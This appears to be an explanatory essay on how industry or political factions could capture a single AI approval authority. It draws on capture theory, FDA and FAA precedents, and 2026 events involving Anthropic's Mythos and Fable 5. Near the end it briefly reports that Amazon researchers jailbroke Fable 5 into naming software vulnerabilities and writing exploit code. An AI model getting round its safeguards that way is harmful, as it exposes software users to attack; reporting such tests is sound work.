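# Capture of a single AI approval authority and the safeguards against it

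## What an AI approval authority does and what capture means

An AI approval authority is a public body whose permission a developer needs before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The usual precedent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. In 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime for AI. As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a full authority of this kind, but officials in both hold some of its powers, and pending proposals would give them more.

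If a single body decides which AI models reach the public, whoever controls that body controls the decision. Developers stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from the outcome, and the politicians who appoint the body's head may care which company is approved. A takeover by either group is commonly called "capture". People use the word loosely, so it needs a definition before anyone can say which safeguards work against it.

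### Forbidden until permitted

Under approval regulation, a firm may not release a product until a regulator permits it. Most products can be sold without such permission, and the law steps in afterwards. Under liability rules, a court makes the firm pay for harm its product has done. Under disclosure rules, the firm must publish or report what it knows about the product, but it may release the product however bad the report looks.

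*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a narrower definition, in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Either part, compulsory testing or a veto, can exist without the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government but gave nobody a veto over release. A town hall that issues trading licences for a fee has a veto but requires no testing. When combined, the two parts strengthen each other. Firms follow the regulator's testing rules because they can't get permission without acceptable results, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's bar for release is probably higher than their own.

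An approval authority also has leverage because companies must keep returning to it. Drug companies make more profit from their newest products than from their old ones, so even rich ones keep needing new approvals. Carpenter and Ezell note that a good reputation with the regulator can make approval faster and more likely. Frontier developers release new models every few months and would depend on their regulator at least as much. This leverage is useful to an honest regulator, but anyone who captures the agency gains all of it too.

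The FDA can order an approved drug off the market, and an AI approval authority would presumably have the same power over released models. A developer would then need the authority's permission to keep a model available as well as to release it.

Drug regulators deal with an identifiable molecule and usually know where to look for trouble, such as in the liver. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI fits this pattern, because it is hard to say what the regulated product is and nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would suit AI badly. The same features matter for capture, because an official who applies a vague standard to uncertain evidence has a lot of room to favor one side, and outsiders have a hard time detecting the bias.

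### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can err by clearing a model that fails the regime's own standard (a *wrongful approval*) or by stopping one that meets it (a *wrongful block*). Both mistakes are defined by the standard, not by outcomes. A model that meets every requirement may still do harm after release, and one that fails them may do none.

The two errors trade off against each other, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the approver's estimate of the probability that a model fails the standard, let *A* be the cost of a wrongful approval and let *B* be the cost of a wrongful block. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of *pA*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. An approver who wants to keep expected costs down clears the model only when

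*p* < *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If a wrongful approval is nine times as harmful as a wrongful block, the authority should approve models with less than a 10 percent chance of failing. If it is ninety-nine times as harmful, the cutoff drops to 1 percent. A stricter cutoff leads to fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful blocks, and only better evidence reduces both.

The inequality also helps describe capture. An industry that wants easier approvals can persuade the agency that *A* is small or that *B* is large. It can also influence the agency's estimate of *p*, since a firm usually knows its product better than the regulator does. The formal models that Carpenter and Ezell review include this advantage. A political faction is less interested in moving the cutoff for everybody than in setting different cutoffs for its friends and its enemies.

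Delay is another kind of error. Under a pure approval regime, a model stays off the market until it is approved, so an approver who never answers has in effect blocked it without giving reasons. Some regimes avoid this with a default rule that sets what happens to a product if the deadline passes without a decision.

### Why a single authority is attractive

Given the danger, why would anyone want a sole approver, a single authority whose decision alone settles whether a model may be released?

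One reason is that few people can do the work. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists whom the developers also want to hire, and dividing them among several agencies would leave each one understaffed. The shortage is worse because AI has no profession comparable in age to medicine, whose science and professional standards the FDA relies on.

Secrecy is another reason for having a single authority. An evaluator may need access to unreleased models, a developer's safeguards, and classified knowledge about weapons or software vulnerabilities. Every extra office with access is another place from which a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) or instructions for misuse could leak.

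Requiring two agencies to agree can also slow a decision. It can take as long as the slower agency needs, and longer if the two disagree. The delay does little harm when a model can wait, but a lot when the model is already in use and has turned out to be dangerous.

The last reason is accountability. The legislature and the public know whom to blame for a decision when one official signs it, but if five bodies share the decision, each can blame the others.

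These are good reasons, and anyone who proposes dividing the authority has to answer them. But they apply to an authority that works as intended. The concentration that lets an honest approver act quickly, in confidence and on its own judgment would let a captured one do the same, and secrecy would make the capture harder to detect.

### What counts as capture

Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the paper on the FDA analogy, and David Moss give the most careful definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They reserve the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly diverts regulation from the public interest toward its own. Under this definition, anyone who alleges capture must first state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute. The accuser must then show that policy shifted from that interest toward what the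 industry wanted, and that the industry sought the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

Each part of the test rules out a kind of unsupported claim. An accuser who doesn't state the public interest at stake is only expressing a preference. If there was no shift, the fault may lie elsewhere. For example, an agency that faithfully applies a weak statute is not captured, though the writing of the statute may be a case of capture. And without industry intent and action, a run of lax decisions might come from understaffing, ideology or incompetence, which are problems that a ban on gifts or revolving-door hiring won't fix.

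Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new agency. It is weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be without any. An AI authority that approved whatever the leading labs submitted and blocked their smaller rivals would probably be strongly captured, since it would add barriers to entry and false reassurance without adding safety. One that set its cutoff somewhat too high but still stopped the worst models would be weakly captured. Safeguards are the remedy for weak capture, while strong capture is an argument for abolishing the agency or starting over.

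The definition covers capture by industry, but it can be extended to politics. Political capture is the use of a regulator's powers to serve a party, leader or faction instead of the purpose for which the law granted them. It can produce either error, a wrongful approval for an ally or a wrongful block on a company whose chief executive has annoyed the president.

This version is harder to apply, because in a democracy elected politicians are supposed to influence regulators. A new government that campaigned on faster approvals and then tells the agency to move its cutoff within the limits of the statute has not captured the agency. A decision based on who the applicant is, rather than on what the model does, is a stronger sign of capture.

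A decision one dislikes is at best very weak evidence of capture. Every approval pleases the applicant, including the correct ones, and honest officials also make mistakes. Suppose an honest approver clears twenty models, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing the standard. On average, one of the twenty approvals will be wrong, and the chance of at least one wrongful approval is about 64 percent.

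Honest people also weigh risks and benefits differently, and the law may allow this. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has outside verifiers judge whether a developer's safety measures ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two competent reviewers could reach opposite answers from the same file. Better evidence of capture would be a pattern over many decisions, unequal treatment of similar applicants, or a record of pressure followed by a change of course.

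### Who holds which power in late 2026

The United States has voluntary review and no general approval regime. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up, with other offices, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. That limited release may come well before the public one.

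Under Section 3(c) of the order, these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The NSA director has no veto, but the role still shows the appeal of a single authority, because one official makes a determination from classified tests after consulting others.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, lacks one too. CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the order lists NIST's director only among the officials to consult. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the center, and no statute establishes it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that a House discussion draft of June 2026 would write CAISI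 into statute and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, but CAISI's tasks would be to evaluate systems and write voluntary guidelines.

Six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, they promised to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee both. The commitments are voluntary, and although Trump has called them "morally binding", no one can enforce them in court.

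On October 4 he set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by February 1, 2027. The Force can recommend an approval regime but can't operate one. Clayton has spoken publicly more about incidents than about releases, and MeriTalk (2026) reported in October that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that, after a later meeting with officials, the companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to convene the oversight committee by January 31.

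Self-policing suits the companies, but that isn't enough to call this record capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The test also requires evidence that the companies' efforts moved the administration off a course it would otherwise have taken. The June order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the president may simply believe that.

The European Commission has considerably more formal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it alone enforces the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, and since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine them for violations, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider doesn't need the Commission's permission before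 release, so this is not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. But a single body can still order a model off the European market, so much of the worry about a captured approver would also apply to a captured Commission.

American proposals differ most on whether the government should be able to stop a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law that would let the government block a model's release, or deter it with fines, when the danger of a catastrophe is serious enough. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government evaluate models but give it no power to block them. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill relies mainly on disclosure, audits and licensed verifiers, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend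 or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, without any other official's agreement. The Secretary is a cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

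## How a regulated industry captures the agency that approves its products

An industry that needs a regulator's permission has a stronger reason than anyone else to influence that regulator, and usually more means of doing so. It can offer officials jobs, fund the agency, or supply most of the people and ideas in the field. Economic theory is a good guide to where capture might start, but there is less evidence that approval agencies actually give in than the common use of the word "capture" suggests.

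### Few firms with a lot at stake

The best-known argument comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who claimed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Most later writing on regulatory capture starts from this article, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

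Stigler compared the incentives that voters and firms have to take part in politics. A voter chooses between parties that have positions on hundreds of issues, so he has little reason to study any one issue. A firm may profit greatly from a single rule, so it learns the details, hires lobbyists and supports friendly candidates. A politician who refuses favors to ten large industries makes determined enemies of them, and few voters notice the refusal.

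Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per person, too little for most people to organize against. The oil refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but Stigler argued that they took the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner who entered the business. He concluded that an industry with political power will usually ask the state to keep rivals out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

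Stigler also had some statistical evidence. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where the railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. He also tested when states began to license occupations such as barbers and architects, but admitted that those results were not robust. Neither test involved an agency that judges the safety of new products.

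Still, the argument fits frontier AI well. An approval authority controls entry to the market by design, and only a handful of laboratories would need its permission regularly. Suppose a weaker test would be worth $200 million to the industry and a campaign for it would cost $10 million. If five laboratories share the gain equally, each gets $40 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still gain $30 million. If a thousand firms share it equally, each gets $200,000, and none will pay for the campaign alone. Meanwhile, the public might bear a slightly higher risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet, which is even harder to organize around than $25 a year.

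The laboratories wouldn't necessarily want weaker tests, though. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established firms can bear the high cost of proving a drug safe and effective more easily than small ones. A leading AI laboratory might therefore welcome an expensive test that its smaller rivals can't afford.

### Limits on what an industry can win

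Regulated industries don't get everything they ask for, as they would if Stigler were entirely right. Peltzman (1976) put Stigler's argument into mathematical form in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* and showed why. The more an industry takes, the more opposition it provokes, and the more it must spend to quiet that opposition. Political costs therefore limit both the winning group's gains and its size. Stigler had treated regulators as passive under pressure, but in Peltzman's version, according to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, they also consider their own political future.

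A simple formula shows the effect. (It is only an illustration, and much cruder than Peltzman's own model.) Let *x* be how far the regulator leans toward the industry, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose the industry's support is worth *ax* to the regulator and public anger costs *bx*², since people barely notice small favors but resent large ones. The regulator's net support is

*ax* − *bx*²,

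which is greatest at *x* = *a*/(2*b*). With *a* and *b* both equal to 10, the regulator leans halfway. If an accident raises *b* to 25, the best choice falls to 0.2.

Partial capture is likely to be more common than complete capture, and to be worst where the public isn't looking. A decision to release a famous model would attract a lot of attention, but the number of attempts a tester gets at breaking the model's safeguards would attract almost none, even though it could matter as much.

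Peltzman later gave up more of the original theory in his chapter of *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), where he conceded that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation when a legislature first proposes it. Once the agency exists, the industry adapts to it and strongly influences what it does. If he is right, a laboratory's opposition to an approval law is weak evidence of how much influence it would later have over the approver.

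### The price of a hidden test result

Stigler and Peltzman explain why an industry wants influence but say little about what happens inside the agency. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole addressed this by treating capture as a deal between a firm and an official who knows something the legislature doesn't. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) is about the regulation of monopolies, but the core of its model also applies to product approval.

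Suppose an official tests a new model and may find a damaging result. The official can report or hide such a result but can't invent one. If the official hides it, the developer gains *R*, the profit from a release that an honest report would have stopped or delayed. Economists call this kind of gain a rent. The developer would spend up to *R* to keep the official quiet.

The official won't receive the full value of what the developer spends. The two sides must conceal the deal, and the payment may have to take a clumsy form, such as a well-paid job three years later. Let *k* be the value to the official of each dollar the developer spends, with *k* between 0 and 1. The best offer the developer can make is then worth *kR* to the official. If the official earns a reward *s* for reporting the result, honesty pays when

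*s* ≥ *kR*.

If a three-month delay would cost a developer $200 million and *k* is only 0.05, the developer can offer the official something worth up to $10 million. A purely selfish official would then need a reward of at least $10 million to report the result, which is more than any legislature will pay a civil servant.

The risk of punishment helps deter the official from accepting a deal. If investigators have a 20 percent chance of exposing it, and exposure would cost the official the equivalent of $5 million in lost career and legal trouble, the expected penalty is $1 million. That is still $9 million less than the developer's best offer. But if the developer had only $15 million riding on the decision, say because it could sell a restricted version in the meantime, its best offer would be worth $750,000, and the threat of exposure would be enough to deter the official.

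Laffont and Tirole conclude that the way to guard an agency against capture is to reduce the stakes interest groups have in its decisions. In price regulation, this means tying less of a firm's profit to its efficiency, even though the firm then has less reason to cut costs. They also find that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, and they measure the inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does.

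Secret tests of unreleased models would make that gap in knowledge very wide, and an all-or-nothing decision on a model that cost billions to build makes *R* very large. Having several laboratories helps somewhat, because they are rivals and one may gain from another's delay. But a rival can expose a hidden result only if it learns of it, and rivalry won't protect anyone when all the laboratories want the same thing, such as an easier test.

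The model leaves out conscience. Most officials wouldn't hide evidence of a serious danger for any price, and those who would might never get an offer. The model is useful because it shows that when *R* is high, an agency relies on either its officials being honest or *k* being close to zero. Much of the practical debate is about legal ways for industry to raise *k*.

### Jobs after office

A future job is the most obvious reward a company can offer an official, because it is legal, valuable and hard to link to any particular decision. People call the movement of staff between agencies and the firms they oversee the revolving door, and they suspect that officials go easy on companies that may later hire them.

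In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of published CVs to follow the careers of American federal and state banking regulators. They compared movements in and out of the agencies with economic conditions and the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for private jobs during booms. Agencies had growing trouble keeping staff, especially the better educated.

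Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more people moved between banks and their regulators, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. They judged this inconsistent with a straightforward trade of favors, since departures to banks would be expected to rise when enforcement was slack if the jobs were a reward for leniency. The pattern fits better with what they call "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire people who understand complicated rules. An official who hopes to be hired for that knowledge may have a reason to keep the rules complicated, but he has no reason to be lenient.

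This is good evidence against the crudest version of the story, but it doesn't rule out favors in individual cases, which statewide totals would hide. Banking also differs from frontier AI in the number of possible employers. A bank examiner has thousands, while a specialist in testing frontier models may have five or six, each able to pay several times a federal salary. Offending one of them would mean losing a valuable job prospect. A cooling-off period, which bars officials from taking such jobs for a set time after leaving office, would lower *k* but also make recruitment harder.

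People already move between the AI industry and government in both directions. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, and White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of these moves is evidence of a bad decision. A government that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would have very few people who could do the work.

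### Fees and deadlines

An industry may also pay for its own regulation. In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA when they apply for approval and the agency commits to deadlines for its reviews. Fees now cover about two thirds of the budget of the FDA's human drugs program. The agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal of the law.

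Drug companies pay the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee itself doesn't reward approval. The money also let the agency hire many more reviewers, after both patients and companies had complained about slow decisions. The concerns are that the agency may come to depend on the companies for funding, and that deadlines may affect how it decides difficult cases.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. After the 1992 law, approvals clustered in the weeks before the deadlines, and those drugs later had more safety problems. As first published, the odds ratios were 5.5 for withdrawal from the market on safety grounds and 4.4 for a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

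The odds ratio of 5.5 is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 percent of the other drugs were withdrawn, a ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of the drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn, but the interval would allow anything from under 3 percent to 36 percent. FDA staff also disputed some of the data, and the journal printed a correction. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

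Difficult drugs take longer to review, which might explain part of the result. The riskier ones would still be under review near a deadline even if it had no effect on anyone's judgment. The bunching is harder to explain this way, since it began with the deadlines. But even if the deadlines did cause bad approvals, that alone wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since patients had wanted faster decisions too.

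An AI authority would have to be more careful than the FDA with industry fees and review deadlines. If five laboratories funded the agency equally, a dispute that drove one of them abroad would cost it a fifth of its income. The laboratories will also press for deadlines much shorter than the FDA's, because a new model may be out of date in months. A reviewer who notices something odd on day 28 of a 30-day review has little time to find out whether it matters.

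### Letting the company certify itself

An agency short of experts may let a regulated company's experts do some of its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify new aircraft designs in the United States, has done this for decades. Boeing employees can be authorized to check designs and approve documents for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for about 18 months, and its majority staff published the results in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

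The committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's authorized representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA. This comes close to Laffont and Tirole's hidden signal, except that the representatives who saw it were on Boeing's payroll, so no side payment was necessary.

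Investigators also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorized representatives who answered, 39 percent reported undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. I would give those cases more weight as evidence of capture than I would give the delegation itself, because they show a company acting and an agency changing course.

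Opinions differ on how much delegation is to blame. An expert panel appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective and that delegation should continue. The FAA could hardly have inspected every part of a modern airliner with its own staff. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, but gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf.

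An AI approval authority would also be tempted to let a developer's employees sign off on parts of the safety case, because they know the model best. If it does, it needs a way to learn what those employees know even when their employer wants to withhold it.

### Shared outlook and shared methods

Capture can also happen without a legally recognized conflict of interest. The law professor James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or see often. Financial regulators before 2008 may have trusted the banks' models because everyone they respected did. In terms of the approval inequality, such an official sincerely believes that the probability of failure is low or that delay is very harmful. Rewards for honesty won't help, because the official isn't hiding anything.

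This sort of influence is also the hardest to prove, since an official may agree with the industry because the industry is right. Frontier AI is a small field in which testers and developers often share friends, training and former employers. They are therefore likely to share some views, but these include worry about catastrophic risk as well as impatience with delay.

Test methods are a more concrete route to capture. In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release and provided for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks. The institute kept this work when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

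The cooperation has had benefits. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. An evaluator that worked less closely with the company might have found the flaws later or not at all.

The danger of capture would grow if an office that writes tests with AI companies' help also gained a veto over their models. A company that helps write a test knows what the test will miss, and can argue for a passing score that its next model will meet. Carpenter and Ezell report that work at the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, shaped the FDA's system of phased trials, but in AI much of the comparable expertise is inside the companies.

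An approval agency also depends on developers for much of its evidence, and Carpenter and Ezell note that developers have incentives to limit what they share. A company can therefore influence a decision by withholding evidence, without persuading or paying anyone.

### The AI industry in Washington

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how capture might happen in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Seven experts mentioned cultural capture through the industry's high status. Most interviewees worried about weak regulation or none, rather than strict rules that keep out competitors.

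The interviews show what informed people feared in 2024. Seventeen experts can't establish how often these things happened.

The companies have since spent much more on politics. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from roughly $720,000 to a little over $3 million. The sums for political campaigns are much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

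Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this spending is evidence of intent but not of any shift in policy. The two groups are also partly working against each other, as Peltzman's version of the theory predicts. But they are fighting publicly over legislation. Their donors may well agree on the details of a test procedure, which are not a subject of campaign advertisements.

### Do approval agencies really give in?

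Carpenter thinks people allege capture far more often than they show it. In his chapter of Lancieri and colleagues' collection, he points out that the drug companies with the most to gain from the 1938 and 1962 drug laws fought both "tooth and nail". He also does not accept Stigler's habit of inferring a regulation's purpose from who benefits, because a large firm can benefit from an agency it has never influenced.

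Carpenter's reason is that a regulator knows more about firms it has dealt with before. Suppose an honest approver clears AI models that have less than a 10 percent chance of failing the standard. It starts by giving every new laboratory a 20 percent chance of failure, and gives that guess as much weight as evidence from five past models. After fifteen clean releases, a laboratory's record counts as one failure in twenty, so its estimated risk is 5 percent and the approver clears its next model. A newcomer with an equally safe model still stands at 20 percent and must supply more evidence, which looks like favoritism from outside. Carpenter reports that a model of regulation built on this logic fits the FDA's behavior far better than Stigler's.

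Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence. An industry can also lose its hold on policy. In 1970–71, Peltzman served on a government committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, killed its plan because the truckers and their union had frightened too many members. Ford revived the idea as president a few years later, when inflation and railroad bankruptcies had made the old system too expensive to defend, and the lobby soon fell apart.

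Approval agencies may also have a reason to resist capture. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter traced much of the FDA's authority to its reputation among doctors, scientists, Congress and the public. An official who clears a dangerous drug risks that reputation, which adds to the reward for honesty in Laffont and Tirole's inequality. Concern for reputation can also make an agency too cautious, because wrongly blocking a product rarely makes the news.

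In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Under the law at the time, approval was automatic unless the agency objected within 60 days. Despite repeated pressure from the company, Kelsey kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

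Kelsey's example doesn't prove that approval agencies are safe from capture, and neither Carpenter nor Ezell has claimed that an AI approver would be. In a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) asked whether approval regulation carries a genuine risk of capture and left the question open. The argument from reputation also applies better to an old agency than a new one, because an AI authority would face its first hard cases with no record to defend and few allies outside the industry. The FDA, by contrast, had been reviewing new drugs for more than twenty years when Kelsey received the thalidomide application.

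## How a political faction captures an approval power

Frances Kelsey could resist a drug company partly because the company couldn't fire her, but the politicians who appoint the head of an approval agency can often fire that person. A faction in government already gives the agency its orders, so it doesn't need to hide a test result or offer anyone a job. It only needs to be able to treat one company differently from another without explaining why.

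In the main American example, a Commerce Department order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks. Officials called the order a security measure and critics called it revenge. The published evidence doesn't rule out either explanation.

### How the pressure builds

A faction usually starts by gaining control of appointments. An approver whom the president appointed and can fire soon learns which companies the president likes, even without instructions. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about a fired trade commissioner, concerned how far Congress may protect such officials from removal. A partisan appointment isn't capture in itself, since most presidents choose people who agree with them.

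A vague standard lets the approver act on a faction's preferences. If the agency can block a model only after it fails a particular test, an official who wants to block it has to show that it failed. If the legal standard is only "unacceptable risk", the official can block almost any frontier model, because all of them have flaws.

The agency can also favor a company through timing. Suppose two laboratories submit equally safe models on the same day, and the agency clears one in four weeks and the other in sixteen. Both decisions are correct, but the second model reaches the market twelve weeks after the first. The agency can easily defend the delay by saying it was being thorough.

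Much of the pressure never becomes a formal decision. An official can phone a company and suggest that it would be wise to cooperate. Americans call this jawboning. The courts set some limits on it, but to enforce them a company has to be willing to sue the agency that will judge its next model.

Most companies would rather comply, and it's easy to see why. Let *c* be the cost of doing what the official asks and *n* the number of decisions the company expects to need from the agency. Let *q* be the added chance that each decision goes against the company if it refuses, and *L* the loss from each bad decision. The company does better to comply when

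*c* < *nqL*.

If the company has four decisions ahead and refusing a request adds a 5 percent risk of losing $500 million at each one, its expected loss from refusing is $100 million. It should therefore agree to any request that costs less than that, even if it thinks the request has no legal basis. The agency blocks nothing in this example, so a count of blocked models would not reveal the pressure. Punishing one company in public also raises every other company's estimate of *q*.

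### Different cutoffs for friends and enemies

Political capture can produce both kinds of error at once. The honest approver in the earlier example uses a 10 percent cutoff. A captured approver quietly uses 16 percent for the president's friends and 4 percent for his enemies, so it clears a friend's model with a 12 percent chance of failing and blocks an enemy's model with a 6 percent chance. Over many such cases, about 12 in 100 of the approvals for friends will be wrongful, as will about 94 in 100 of the blocks on enemies.

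The overall approval rate may look normal. If friends and enemies submit equal numbers of models, with risks in each group spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent, the honest approver clears a quarter of each group. The captured one clears 40 percent of the friends' models and 10 percent of the enemies', which is still a quarter overall. An outsider would have to compare similar models from different companies to notice the bias.

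A wrongful approval is also less likely to be discovered than a wrongful block, because a blocked company complains while a wrongly approved one keeps quiet. The public may find out about the approval only if the model does harm.

### The White House and Mythos

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in early April 2026. The company considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it gave access only to a group of organizations that could use it to repair their own systems. The group had about 50 members, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more.

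On April 29, an administration official said that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Security was an obvious worry, because a small group of unauthorized users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Officials reportedly also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's work. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and described its talks with the government about adding users as collaborative.

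When the government raised its worry about computing power, it was acting partly as a customer that wanted to protect its own access. That worry is unrelated to whether a model is safe to share. The government objected in private talks, when no law required Anthropic to ask permission.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic has challenged in court with mixed results (Harris and Cho, 2026, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). By late April, however, the White House was trying to repair relations because its agencies wanted Mythos.

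### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

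Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells computing services to the government. At least five other companies called officials too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the test.

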